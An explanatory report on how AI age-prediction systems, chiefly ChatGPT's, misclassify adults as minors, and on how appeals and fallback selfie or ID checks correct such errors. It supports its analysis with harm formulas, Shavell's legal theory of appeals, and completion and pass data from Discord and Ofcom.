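# Appeals and Fallback Age Checks for Adults Misclassified as Minors

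## How do adults get classed as minors, and how can they correct it?

Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age or age group. The oldest form online is a box where people type in their date of birth, which anyone can get past by lying. Some large services have therefore added age prediction, which is software that infers a user's age group from account behaviour without asking the user for anything. YouTube has used it since 2025, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026). OpenAI was already flagging some ChatGPT users in November 2025 and announced a wider rollout in January 2026.

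A service that predicts age restricts accounts that seem to belong to people under 18. Some of these accounts belong to adults, so the service usually lets them regain full access, typically by submitting a selfie or a photo of an identity document. This takes time and requires personal data, some adults can't do it, and the check sometimes gets their age wrong again.

### Two kinds of mistake, and one dial

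A false positive is an adult whom the system treats as a minor, and a false negative is a minor whom it treats as an adult. Some biometrics papers use "false positive" the other way round, for a minor who passes as an adult, because their systems test whether a person is an adult.

Prediction software typically produces something like a probability that the account holder is a minor, and the service restricts accounts above a threshold it chooses. If the software gives a night-shift nurse a 30% chance of being under 18, she gets the teenagers' version of the chatbot when the threshold is 20%, but not when it is 50%. With the same software, the service can't lower the threshold to catch more minors without also restricting more adults.

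OpenAI's announcements and help pages give no number for the threshold, but the company wrote in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that it puts teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom when these conflict. Its launch post, *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), adds that the company defaults to the safer experience when it is unsure of someone's age or has incomplete information, as it would with any new account.

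According to OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the software uses the general topics a person talks about, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how and when they use the account, and how long the account has existed. The launch post also lists the user's stated age, but OpenAI says the software can override a date of birth given at sign-up. Paying for a subscription doesn't seem to guarantee being classified as an adult either. In November 2025, during an early phase of the rollout, PiunikaWeb (2025) reported on a flagged subscriber who wanted to know why their credit card payments hadn't counted as proof.

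### Why a small error rate catches many adults

Most ChatGPT users are adults, so even a low error rate could misclassify millions of them. Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction in ChatGPT ahead of Adult Mode release* (2026) put the total at 800 million weekly users. About 100 million of those are under 18, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. That leaves roughly 700 million adults. If the software classified 99% of them correctly, it would still flag about 7 million as minors.

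The same arithmetic gives the share of flagged accounts that belong to adults. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI's system at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. If so, it correctly flagged the other 88 million minors. At a 1% adult error rate, OpenAI would flag 95 million accounts, of which 7 million (about 7%) would belong to adults. The table shows the results for other error rates. The rates in the left-hand column are assumed because the true rate isn't public.

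| Share of adults wrongly flagged (assumed) | Adults flagged | Adults as a share of all flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7 million | under 1% |
| 1% | 7 million | 7% |
| 5% | 35 million | 28% |
| 12% | 84 million | 49% |

If the software misclassified adults as often as it reportedly misclassified minors, about half of the people in the teen experience would be adults (last row).

These numbers are rough. They are based on weekly users, but OpenAI runs age prediction only on consumer plans, so the real counts would be somewhat lower. The share of flagged accounts that belong to adults also depends on the mix of users. On a service where only 2% of users were minors, the same software with a 1% adult error rate would be wrong about more than a third of the accounts it flagged.

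Repeated predictions also raise the number of adults who are ever misclassified. OpenAI says that age predictions can change over time, so an adult whom the software classed correctly in spring may get flagged in autumn. If each new prediction carried an independent 1% risk of error, about 11% of adults would be flagged at least once over twelve predictions. The risks surely aren't independent, because the same person with the same habits will mostly get the same result, so the share of adults ever flagged in this example would be below 11%, but probably above 1%.

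### How often it really happens

Some adults do end up in the teen experience. In early 2026, TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that this had happened to "more than a few adult subscribers". The article gives no count, and the Reddit users it quotes object to the idea of sending a selfie rather than report that OpenAI misjudged their age. PiunikaWeb's earlier article is better evidence because it describes particular users whom OpenAI had flagged, one of whom started a thread that drew hundreds of upvotes.

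The Reddit complaints show that some adults are misclassified as minors, but they are almost no help in estimating how many. People post when they are annoyed, and with 700 million adults on the service, even an error rate of one in 100,000 would annoy 7,000 people. That is enough to fill some Reddit threads, so the threads are consistent with that rate as well as with a rate of 5%.

OpenAI does not appear to have published how often its age prediction system misclassifies adults. In its posts and help pages on the system, the company concedes that it is imperfect and promises improvement, but gives no figure for adults. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was adding under-18 evaluations to its system cards, the technical documents that accompany its models. As the company describes them, these evaluations cover how the chatbot handles sensitive subjects with teenagers, not how well the software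 distinguishes teenagers from adults.

The 12% figure is a false negative rate, so it can't be used to estimate the share of adults classed as minors. Software that misses 12% of minors might flag 1% of adults or 20%, depending on how well it separates the two groups and where OpenAI has set the threshold.

Outside scrutiny has also focused mostly on false negatives. In August 2026, Torney and Radesky wrote *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* for Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families. They asked how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or who gave a false age, but did not ask about misclassified adults. The group published its own test in October. According to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users*, testers used accounts registered to adults and sent 982 prompts over a week, with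 references to middle school, puberty and homework. Some prompts stated that the user was 13, but OpenAI's system did not move the accounts into the teen experience.

OpenAI disputes the report, saying that much of the testing may have finished before parental controls were fully activated, according to Associated Press' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI, according to the same article.

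In this test, a week of very blunt teenage talk apparently wasn't enough to get a user classed as a minor. If that result holds up, it is somewhat less likely that a parent would be flagged for a few questions about algebra homework, although TechRadar suggested that asking about teen-relevant topics could be enough. This is weak evidence, because a week may be too short for the prediction to update.

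OpenAI could narrow the uncertainty without new research by publishing how many flagged users go on to prove they are adults. That figure would give a rough minimum for the number of false positives, because some misclassified adults will never try the check, although some minors will get through it.

### What happens to a flagged account

OpenAI automatically moves flagged accounts into ChatGPT for Teens, which is a mode of the ordinary chatbot rather than a separate app. It launched the mode under that name in August with *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), but had restricted flagged accounts in a similar way since at least November 2025. The mode reduces graphic violence and gore, viral challenges that could encourage risky behaviour, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. It also reduces content that promotes extreme beauty standards, unhealthy dieting or body shaming. These limits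 affect someone drafting a crime novel much more than someone working on spreadsheets.

The mode also comes with features meant for school. A second OpenAI help page, *ChatGPT for Teens*, lists homework reminders, study prompts, suggestions to take a break, and a warning before some image uploads. The mode applies to both free and paid personal plans. The account stays active, and OpenAI shows no ads in it.

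An adult whose account is reclassified this way gets an email and a prompt in ChatGPT to verify their age, instead of the introduction that teenagers see. They can also check Settings > Account > Age, which shows only the account's age category and doesn't let them edit their date of birth.

To correct the category, the user selects "Verify age" and completes a check run by Persona, an outside identity-verification company. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID, or both. A selfie-only check presumably uses facial age estimation, in which software estimates age from a face without identifying the person. In an ID check, Persona reads the date of birth on the ID and compares its photo with a selfie. The ID must be valid and legible, with a full name, a date of birth and a clear photo, though the user may cover the ID number. OpenAI says people who can't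 take a selfie can use an ID, but doesn't explain how the photo comparison works in that case.

If Persona confirms that the user is 18 or older, OpenAI removes the teen protections, sometimes after a short delay. It also stops running age prediction on the account, so the same adult shouldn't be flagged again. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an estimated age, but not the images.

If the check fails, the teen protections may stay on. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* explains the two messages a user may see. One asks the user to try again later, and can appear when someone starts the check and cancels it. The other tells the user to contact support, and can mean that they have used up their attempts. The page doesn't specify how many attempts users get. An adult whose face looks young or whose licence can't be read depends on a support agent once those attempts run out.

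### Who can use the check

At launch, OpenAI promised that wrongly placed users would "always have a fast, simple way" to restore their access, but it now says on its help page that the availability of age verification varies by account. It also warns that a fault in its mobile apps has been showing the "Verify age" option to people who aren't eligible. To confirm eligibility, a user has to sign in through a web browser and see whether the Persona process opens.

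If an updated prediction moved an adult's account from the adult experience into ChatGPT for Teens, the owner can verify their age at any time. OpenAI now makes that commitment only to this group. In "other situations," it only tells users to check whether the option appears in their settings. The page doesn't list these situations, but they seem to include adults whose accounts were in the teen experience from the start, for instance because they mistyped their birth year at signup. Some of these adults will find the option available.

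In Italy, OpenAI requires users to verify their age for legal reasons, whether or not the software has flagged them. Someone who misses the deadline can lose access to their account until they complete a recovery check through the payments company Stripe. Passing that check restores access but doesn't change the age category, so an adult in the teen experience must then also verify through Persona. In *ChatGPT Age verification issue*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one Italian user wrote that nothing happened after they completed verification, and several others described the same problem.

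### Appeals, fallback checks and checking in advance

People often call all of these options "appeals", and Biometric Update, a trade publication, describes the Persona step as an appeals process. More precise terms are useful because the options require adults to do different things.

In an appeal, a user who has been classed as a minor gives reasons why the decision is wrong, and someone reconsiders it. PiunikaWeb reported in 2025 that a subscriber replied to OpenAI's email and pointed out that their Google account was more than 18 years old, and that OpenAI changed the age by hand without asking for an ID. The account's age is good evidence of adulthood, but a selfie check could not have taken it into account. This is a single report, though, and the help page doesn't list such a reply as a standard way to correct the category. It gives an email address for questions about age prediction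 and for objections to how OpenAI uses data for it.

A fallback check is a second check the service offers when the first is inconclusive or goes against the user. The Persona step is an example. The new result replaces the old guess, and nobody reviews why the software flagged the account. Fallback checks can handle millions of people, which support staff reading emails can't, but an adult who fails one for an irrelevant reason has no chance to explain.

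Some adults can avoid being misclassified by verifying their age in advance. OpenAI says that users who don't want it to predict their age can verify with Persona instead, if the option is available on their account. These adults have to submit an image of their face or a document, even though the software might never have flagged them.

All three need some kind of proof, and services and their suppliers work with several:

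- With a selfie, software estimates the user's age from their face.
- With an ID, the checker reads the date of birth from an official document, and often matches the photo to a selfie.
- With a credit card, the service infers that the user is an adult because card issuers generally require it. (One user in the Italian forum thread mentions a card option, though OpenAI's current help pages don't list it.)
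- With an age range from an app store, the phone's operating system or store tells the app which age bracket the account falls into, often relying on what the user or a parent declared.
- With a digital wallet, the user keeps an official document on their phone and can share only the fact that they are over 18.
- With a reusable credential, the user proves their age once to a checking company and then presents the result to other services without repeating the check.

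## How much harm does a correction route remove?

A correction route helps only the misclassified adults who use it successfully, and using it has its own drawbacks. How much harm it removes therefore depends on how much the restriction harms these adults, how many of them try to lift it, and what happens to those who try.

### What a false positive costs an adult

The most obvious harm is the loss of functions, which matters mainly to people who used ChatGPT for the things the teen mode restricts. The teen mode also affects people who treat the chatbot as a companion. MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) reports that the mode tells users clearly that ChatGPT is an AI without consciousness, feelings or emotions, to discourage them from forming relationships with it. Some adults would find these reminders patronising, and others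 might not mind them.

The harm also grows the longer an adult is kept in the teen mode, though not always evenly. A week matters little to most people but a lot to a novelist with a deadline that week.

Misclassified adults also experience being treated as children, and restoring access doesn't undo that, because it happens as soon as they learn about the flag. TechRadar suggested that for many users the extra click mattered less than being misread by a chatbot and having to give it more personal details to correct the mistake.

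Some adults will leave the service instead. They lose whatever made it better than the next best chatbot, along with any saved chats they leave behind, and they have the nuisance of switching. This roughly limits the harm, since an adult with a good alternative doesn't have to put up with the teen mode for long. The harm can be greater if competing services also flag the same person as a minor.

The harm from a wrongful refusal varies even more outside chatbots. Ma, Dumaru and colleagues (2026) note in *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem* that a wrongful refusal may delay someone briefly at one website and block a lawful purchase at another. They reviewed 85 publications on age assurance for children and found none that used human-computer interaction methods to study the people whom a check refuses. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of the harm to adults either,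 so the numbers below are illustrative.

### A formula for the harm that remains

Five quantities are enough for a simple estimate:

- **H** is the harm to an adult who stays restricted.
- **s** is the share of misclassified adults who start the check.
- **g** is the share of starters who regain full access.
- **k** is the cost of the check to each person who starts it, including time, effort and exposure of personal data.
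- **w** is the harm that a successful adult suffers before regaining access.

The average residual harm per false positive is then:

**H(1 − sg) + sk + sgw**

The first term is the harm to adults who stay restricted because they never start the check or because they fail it. The second is the burden of the check itself, which falls on everyone who starts it, including those who fail. The third is the harm to adults who pass, during the time they wait.

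Suppose H is 100, s is 0.6, g is 0.8, k is 10 and w is 5. The restoration rate is sg, or 48%. The residual harm is 52 + 6 + 2.4 = 60.4, so the correction route removes 39.6% of the original harm.

Suppose a service misclassifies 100 adults as minors. Forty never start the check and suffer a harm of 100 each. Another 12 start it but fail and suffer a harm of 110 each, so they are worse off than if the service had never offered a check. The remaining 48 regain access but still suffer a harm of 15 each.

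If harm builds up evenly over time and an adult would stay restricted for a year without a correction, a w of 5 means about 18 days in teen mode. But if being treated as a child hurts the adult all at once, w could be that high even when the check takes five minutes.

The same formula can be rearranged to give the harm removed:

**s × [g(H − w) − k]**

The part in square brackets is the average benefit to an adult who starts the check. In the example it is 0.8 × 95 − 10 = 66. If fewer than about 11% of these adults succeeded and the other numbers stayed the same, the average would be negative, and getting more adults to start the check would increase the total harm.

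The table shows what would happen if a service perfected one part of the process and left the rest alone.

| Change to the example | Harm removed |
|---|---|
| None | 39.6% |
| Successful adults suffer no harm before regaining access (w = 0) | 42.0% |
| The check costs adults nothing (k = 0) | 45.6% |
| Every starter regains access (g = 1) | 51.0% |
| Every misclassified adult starts the check (s = 1) | 66.0% |

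With these numbers, getting more adults to start the check produces the largest gain, partly because s has the most room to improve in this example. If 95% of adults started the check and only half of them passed, raising the pass rate would matter much more.

In practice, a service also can't change one quantity without affecting others. A cheaper check should attract more adults, so the 45.6% in the table probably understates the benefit of making it free. A service could make the check quicker by accepting blurrier photos or fewer kinds of ID, but more adults might then fail it.

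The formula covers only adults whom the software has misclassified. It leaves out minors who get through the check and adults who verify in advance but would not have been misclassified.

### Why the restoration rate can mislead

Staying restricted would harm some adults more than others, although the worked example uses the same loss for every adult. The harm a correction route removes therefore depends heavily on which adults regain access.

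Suppose that half of the misclassified adults would lose 180 and the other half would lose 20, so the average is still 100. The check succeeds for 80% of those who try it. If only the first half try it, 40% of all misclassified adults regain access and 72% of the harm goes away. If only the second half try it, 40% again regain access, but only 8% of the harm goes away.

Both figures leave out the burden of the check itself. If that burden equals 10 units of harm for each person who tries the check, the route removes 67% of the harm in the first case and 3% in the second. The restoration rate is the same in both cases, so a company that reported only that rate would hide the difference.

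A better measure would multiply the restoration rate by the average harm that the restored adults would otherwise have suffered. That average is 180 in the first case and 20 in the second. It is much harder to observe than the restoration rate, because a service can count completed checks but can't see how much harm each one prevented. The service could get some indication by asking users why they started the check, or by comparing how they used the service before and after the flag.

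There is a decent reason to expect something closer to the first case. According to its help page, OpenAI doesn't require flagged users to verify their age, so adults can carry on in the teen mode. If going through the check is as bad as 10 units of harm and it works 80% of the time, it is worth trying only for adults who would suffer more than 12.5 units by staying restricted (ignoring the wait). People with little at stake will tend not to bother, so a low restoration rate may partly reflect sensible decisions to ignore a minor nuisance.

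But adults who lose a lot in the teen mode may also find the check harder to complete. Someone who uses a chatbot to talk about their sexuality or an illness might lose a lot, and might be especially reluctant to link the account to their face or passport. Others lack a document that the check accepts. If these adults make up much of the high-harm group, the result will be closer to the second case. Finding out which effect is stronger requires more data than restoration rates alone.

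### Shavell's argument for appeals

Courts also make mistakes and can correct only some of them. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, asks why a legal system should have appeals when it could spend the money on better trials. He answers that people who lose a case often have information about whether the court got it wrong. If those with good grounds are the ones who appeal, the higher court can correct many errors while hearing only a small share of cases. Better trials would cost more in every case, including those the court would have decided correctly anyway.

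The same reasoning favours prediction followed by a check over checking everyone. Take the numbers from the first example and assume that the software misclassifies 1% of adults. The average residual harm across all adults is 1% of 60.4, or about 0.6 per person. Checking the age of every adult would cost each of them 10, even if nobody failed. On these numbers, prediction with a correction route is better for adults as long as the software misclassifies fewer than about 17% of them. (This says nothing about how many minors each system would catch.)

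Shavell's argument works best when wronged people appeal and others don't. *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* (1996) gives the exact condition. An appeal must cost less than the expected gain (the chance of winning multiplied by what the person would win) for people the court wronged, and more than the expected gain for people it judged correctly. The state can charge a fee if appeals are so cheap that everyone files one, or pay a subsidy if they are so expensive that even wronged people don't.

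Real courts sort people less neatly than this. Shavell (2010) reports in *On the Design of the Appeals Process* that about three-quarters of appeals in the United States fail, and that many people who lose at trial find an appeal too expensive. This failure rate suggests that many people appeal with weak cases, although a failed appeal doesn't prove that the first decision was right.

In *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* (1995), Edward Schwartz objected that Shavell treats judges as automatons, and argued that the sorting would undermine itself. If only wronged people appealed, a rational judge could infer from the appeal itself that the first court had made a mistake. Judges would then reverse every appealed decision, and people with bad cases would start appealing too. Shavell replied that judges should ignore this inference, and that legal practice already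 discourages them from relying on it.

This objection has less force for a fallback check, because the checker is largely automated. Software that estimates age from a selfie gives the same result whether or not asking for a check is evidence of adulthood. The objection could matter more for appeals by email, where a support agent might reason that a teenager probably wouldn't bother to write.

### Do age checks meet the conditions?

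An adult who wants to correct a false positive has an advantage over most people who lose in court, because adults know their own age and so know for certain that the decision is wrong. A litigant may need a lawyer to say whether the judge misapplied the law.

Adults need to know they have been classified as minors before they can appeal. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) points out that users know when an ID check or face scan is evaluating them, but behavioural prediction can assess them without their knowledge, using criteria they can't see. It also describes a public worry that users would have little recourse against mistakes.

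OpenAI emails adults when it moves their accounts into the teen mode, but adults whose accounts started out there may not get an email. Some will find the age setting on their own, but others may assume that ChatGPT refuses certain requests from everyone.

In the formula, this lowers s. If 75% of misclassified adults realise what has happened and 80% of those start the check, s is 0.6, as in the example. If only half realise, s falls to 0.4 and the route removes 26.4% of the harm instead of 39.6%. A clear notice could prevent that loss without any improvement to the check.

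The check also has to separate adults from minors. Correctly flagged teenagers know they are minors, but some still want the adult version, so starting the check is only weak evidence that the software was wrong. Suppose a minor would gain as much from passing as the average adult in the example but has only a 30% chance of passing. The expected gain from trying is about 29 for the minor and 76 for the adult, so both have reason to try a check whose burden is 10 on the same scale.

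Following Shavell, the service could raise the cost to 30, which would deter the minor but not the adult. But adults would bear the higher cost too, so the harm removed would fall from 39.6% to 27.6% even if just as many of them started the check. A court fee raises money for the state, while extra verification steps waste everyone's time and benefit nobody.

The problem is worse because some adults have less to lose than others. In the two-group example, an adult who would lose only 20 has an expected gain of 16 from trying. Any burden high enough to deter the minor would also deter this adult. The burden alone could keep the minor out and let this adult in only if the minor had less than about a 16% chance of passing the check.

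Appealing doesn't have to be equally hard for adults and minors. Schwartz doubted that courts could make appeals more expensive for people with bad cases, because the state can't tell in advance who they are. An age check automatically makes appeals somewhat harder for minors, because an adult can use their own face or licence, while a teenager may have to use someone else's or fool the camera. The size of this difference depends on how reliable the check is, and it may be close to zero for a 17-year-old who looks 25.

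The last condition is that the check places little burden on the adults who need it. Even when the check takes only a few minutes, k also includes having to give an image of one's face or an identity document to an outside company. Lueks and colleagues cite a large Australian study from 2024 in which about 38% of adults felt comfortable sharing a face scan or voice print to prove their age online, and about two-thirds felt comfortable showing an official ID. Only about 16% were comfortable with technology that tracks their online activity to guess their age. Elsewhere in the paper, they say the same study found people more comfortable with facial estimation than with giving an ID document, so it isn't clear which of those two methods people preferred.

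So the check may bother people less than the age prediction that made it necessary. But if most people dislike face scans, k is probably far from negligible for many adults on a service that offers only a selfie check. Stated comfort is weak evidence of behaviour, so the share of people who finish a check could be higher or lower.

This burden also falls on someone who didn't make the mistake. In Shavell's 2010 analysis, people decide whether to appeal based on their own costs and benefits, which can differ from society's. A misclassified adult has no reason to consider how their result might help other users, although OpenAI could use verified ages to learn which kinds of adults its software misclassifies. OpenAI says it uses what it learns from running age prediction to refine the model, but doesn't specify whether this includes the results of checks.

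Shavell (2006) argues in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* that appeals also improve judges' initial decisions, because judges expect a higher court to review them. For this to work with age prediction, the service would have to lose something, such as money or reputation, when an adult passes a check. OpenAI doesn't publish how many of its flags adults overturn, so any reputational pressure is weak. A service may even be willing to flag more adults if it thinks the check makes its mistakes easy to correct.

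## How many misclassified adults finish the check?

To regain full access, an adult whom the software has flagged must notice the restriction, learn that it can be lifted, start the check, finish it and pass it. The first three stages determine s in the formula, and the last two determine g. If 90% of those who reached each stage got through it, 59% of flagged adults would regain access. If 80% did, only 33% would.

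OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a figure for any of the stages. The fullest public figures come from the transparency report of Discord (2026), a chat platform built around gaming, and from the *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, which examined 32 online services. Nearly all of these figures count adults and minors together.

### Finding out

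OpenAI emails the adults it reclassifies, but Discord tells users that it will never ask them to confirm their age by email or text. It also tells them not to click links in messages that do. This protects users from phishing, but adults have to find out inside the app that they've been classified as minors, for instance when they try to open an age-restricted channel.

Some restrictions are easy to overlook. For users in the teen group, Discord sends direct messages from people they aren't friends with to a separate inbox, and only confirmed adults can turn this off. An adult who sees no new messages may assume that nobody wrote. Discord also blurs images it has flagged as sensitive, which is hard to miss. It applies nearly the same restrictions to accounts whose age group it hasn't determined yet, so it can restrict an adult before its software has made any prediction about them.

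There seems to be no figure for the share of misclassified adults who notice. Ofcom surveyed 8- to 17-year-olds with social media profiles after new child-safety duties took effect in July 2025. Of these, 56% had noticed some change online, but only 11% said they could no longer use something they had used before. Ofcom cautions that age-inference software may change what children see without their noticing. The survey can't show how many restricted children failed to notice, because nobody knows how many of those surveyed the services had restricted.

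An adult who notices the misclassification still has to learn that it can be corrected. Discord's help page sends them to the account settings and says that confirming their age usually takes a few minutes. When Ofcom asked its 32 services about appeals, 15 described customer support or a manual review, 15 let users try a different kind of check, and two only let users repeat the same check.

Clearer notices would help adults, but they also attract minors. Since December 2025, Australian law has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance update from eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, reports that at least one platform told users who had declared an age under 16 that they could take an age check if they had entered their age incorrectly. The platform said it wanted to avoid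 blocking people who had made a genuine mistake, but eSafety thought it obvious that many children would try the check. So if a platform improves its notices and more people start the check, it can't assume that the extra users are adults.

### Deciding to start

Many adults probably don't start the check because they have little need to. Discord says in *Getting Global Age Assurance Right* that most users never open age-restricted content or change their default safety settings. Those who don't verify keep their account, friends, direct messages and voice chat. Discord wrote this after a backlash against its age checks, so it had reason to make the restrictions sound minor.

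Ofcom's data fits the claim, however. Five of the social media services it examined ask for a check only when someone tries to reach restricted content or features. Between July and November 2025, only 2% to 5% of their active UK users completed a check in any month. Most of the other users probably never saw a prompt, so these figures aren't completion rates.

Distrust also keeps people from starting. *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach* (2026), from the US digital rights group EFF, argues that users can't see how well Discord's safeguards work. It adds that many are understandably sceptical after a breach that involved age-check data, and mentions people who rely on pseudonyms. EFF campaigns against mandatory age checks, and it gives reasons for refusing but doesn't count how many people refused. Distrustful adults don't all give up, since low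 acceptance can also lead people to get around a check, as Lueks and colleagues point out.

Completion also depends on which kinds of proof are offered. One pornography provider in Ofcom's sample offered five methods but no face scan. Of the checks its users completed, 55% used a checking company's estimate of the person's age based on their email address, and 24% went through their mobile phone network. In an Ofcom survey of people aged 16 and over who had visited pornography sites, eight in ten felt uncomfortable about proving their age with a credit card.

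These users may have chosen email for privacy or because it was quick. They also had more reason than most chatbot users to worry about exposure. Still, the result suggests that a service that accepts only a selfie or an ID, as OpenAI does according to its current help pages, will lose some adults who would have accepted another method.

### Finishing

An adult who starts the check may have no camera on their computer, or the upload may fail or the process hang, as several Italian ChatGPT users reported. Users may also abandon a check that takes too long. Twelve pornography services in Ofcom's sample accepted digital identity services, including reusable credentials, but these accounted for only 2% of completed checks on the pornography services. One provider withdrew the option after a week because the process was long and users were abandoning it.

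That provider was answering a legal demand for information, so its account is more credible than the abandonment figures in identity-checking companies' marketing. A company that sells a faster check benefits if abandonment looks like a large problem. Its figure may still be right, but it is hard to use without knowing who the company counted as starting the check, whether it counted people who came back later as abandoning it, and how many were minors.

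Discord publishes better numbers than these. In *Getting Global Age Assurance Right*, it promised to report how many users it asked to verify their age, which methods they used, and how often its software determined a user's age without asking. Its transparency report covers the first two but not the third. The table totals the monthly figures, grouped by the countries where Discord had introduced checks.

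| Period | Countries | Users prompted | Completed, as a share of prompted | Passed, as a share of completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–November 2025 | UK | 3.3 million | 26.8% | 93.2% |
| December 2025–February 2026 | UK, Australia | 3.2 million | 30.3% | 98.7% |
| March 2026 | UK, Australia, Brazil | 1.5 million | 29.2% | 97.9% |
| All nine months | | 8.0 million | 28.7% | 96.4% |

Overall, 27.6% of prompted users passed. Most prompted users weren't false positives, so this figure isn't a restoration rate. In the UK, Discord doesn't use its age prediction software to sort users, so it asks anyone who wants restricted content to confirm their age. The company described the same arrangement for Australia and Brazil in early 2026.

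The 8 million also includes minors, many of whom had good reason to stop at the prompt. If 30% of the prompted users were minors and none of them completed the check, then 41% of the adults completed it. Discord doesn't publish the share of minors, so the 30% is only an example.

Repeated prompts could make the completion rate look even lower. Suppose Discord prompts 100 adults, and 50 complete the check in the first month while the other 50 ignore a prompt in each of three months. If Discord counts each person once for every month they are prompted, its table would show 200 prompted users and 50 completions, or 25%, although half the adults finished.

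Discord's 27.6% also leaves out adults who never saw a prompt. Some misclassified adults would be among them, so the figure looks too high as a restoration rate. The minors and the repeats make it look too low, so the actual restoration rate could be above or below 27.6%.

Discord also doesn't say how many users started the check, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 71% who didn't complete it closed the prompt at once and how many gave up halfway through. A better explanation might help users who closed the prompt, while a better camera screen might help those who gave up partway.

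### Passing

Very few people who completed Discord's check failed it. About 79% of those who passed used a face scan and 23% used an ID. These add up to more than 100%, so some users presumably passed both. The pass rate was lowest in August 2025, at 85%. Discord doesn't explain the dip.

Ofcom found much lower rates elsewhere. Across the services it analysed, an average of 57.8% of users who completed a check between July and November 2025 were classified as adults. The average was 65% for pornography sites, 70% for dating services, and 83% for social media services that put restricted material behind a check. The overall figure is lower than all three of these averages, presumably because Ofcom gave more weight to large services with low rates.

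The rates also varied by method:

| Method | Users who came out as adults |
|---|---|
| Open banking (the user's bank confirms their age) | 96% |
| Photo ID matching | 73% |
| Facial age estimation | 58% |
| Credit card | 40% |

Some of the people who didn't pass were minors, so a lower figure doesn't prove that a method is worse for adults. Many services also use an age buffer with face scans, so a 22-year-old who needs an estimate of 25 may fail the scan and then pass with an ID. Ofcom couldn't tell how many users passed a later check, so its figures probably understate how many adults eventually passed.

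On Discord, at least, far more people drop out of the check than fail it. Misclassified adults may do worse at the check than Discord's users did, because many are probably in their late teens or early twenties, the ages at which face scans are least reliable at telling adults from minors.

Allowing more attempts helps adults who failed because of bad lighting or an unsteady hand, but it also gives minors more chances to pass by mistake. eSafety reports that recommended practice allows at most five attempts with the same method, but that some platforms have allowed more than ten.

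### Adults who gave up, and others who disappeared

Visitor numbers are another indication of how people respond to age checks. Ofcom used estimates for 58 pornography sites from Similarweb, a web analytics company. Average daily visitors fell sharply at the sites that introduced checks in July 2025 but stayed broadly stable at the sites that never did.

Some of the missing visitors were minors whom the checks rightly stopped. Ofcom tracked which sites a panel of children visited, and five of them used pornography sites both before and after the checks began. Their visits to Pornhub, which introduced checks in between, fell from 122 to eight. Five children are too few to estimate how much of the overall fall came from minors.

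Other visitors went elsewhere. Ten of the 17 sites without age checks in the analysis gained traffic, by between 8% and 365%, and the largest percentage gains were at sites that started with very little traffic. Ofcom also cites two American studies that tracked site visits, *Are you 18?* by Agarwal, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (2026) and *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* by Brown, Davis and Pope (2026). Both found that users moved from sites with checks to sites without them.

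Some users stayed but hid their location with a VPN, which makes their traffic seem to come from another country. Similarweb's UK estimates miss some of these people, so they look like users who left. In an Ofcom survey, 5% of 11- to 17-year-olds reported using a VPN in the past six months to reach content or features meant for older people. Children may not admit to this, and the figure does not cover adults.

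Ofcom doesn't divide the fall in traffic among these groups, so its figures don't show how many adults refused the check and went without pornography. That number would only partly apply to ChatGPT anyway, because a pornography site turns away everyone who doesn't complete its check, and visitors can easily find a similar site. Flagged ChatGPT users can stay in teen mode, so they have less reason to leave but also less need to finish the check.

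Counting accounts can also mislead. In Australia, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025. eSafety stresses that these aren't 4.7 million people, since many users had several accounts and some accounts were inactive. An adult who loses three accounts might restore only the one they use, which would count as a 33% restoration rate even though they got back everything they wanted.

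Many of the removals were correct. In a study of more than 4,000 children and their families, eSafety found that the share of under-16s with a social media account fell from 52.4% to 42.1% in three months. But 81.5% of the children still used some age-restricted platform, down only 4.4 percentage points, according to Biometric Update's *No age checks for half of Australian kids but social media accounts*. Misclassified adults could also keep using a service through a new account, or without one, and never be counted among those who passed a check.

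### Why few appeals don't mean few errors

Appeals against moderation decisions suggest how many people contest a decision they dislike. Between March 2025 and March 2026, excluding spam, Discord took 6.3 million actions such as warnings and temporary restrictions, and permanently disabled 3.2 million accounts. It received appeals from 585,307 accounts, equal to about 6% of the 9.6 million decisions. Some accounts received more than one decision, so the share of affected users who appealed is probably higher.

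Discord lifted penalties on 10.4% of the accounts that appealed. This success rate is almost no guide to age checks, because many people who appeal a moderation decision did break the rules, whereas misclassified adults always have a valid case. The share of users who appeal is a slightly better guide, since misclassified adults also have to notice the decision and find out how to challenge it. But the incentive to appeal depends on how much the user loses. A warning may take nothing away, a permanent ban takes away the whole account, and the teen mode falls somewhere in between.

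A low appeal rate also can't show that a platform makes few errors. Suppose two platforms each flag a million accounts. The first misclassifies 10,000 adults, of whom 5% appeal, and the second misclassifies 1,000, of whom 50% appeal. Both receive 500 appeals from misclassified adults, although the first made ten times as many errors. A platform can also lower its appeal rate by making the appeal button hard to find.

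Discord launched in-app appeals at the end of 2025 and expects the number of appeals to settle as users get to know the process. Until then, any change in that number could come from the new in-app option rather than from better or worse age decisions.

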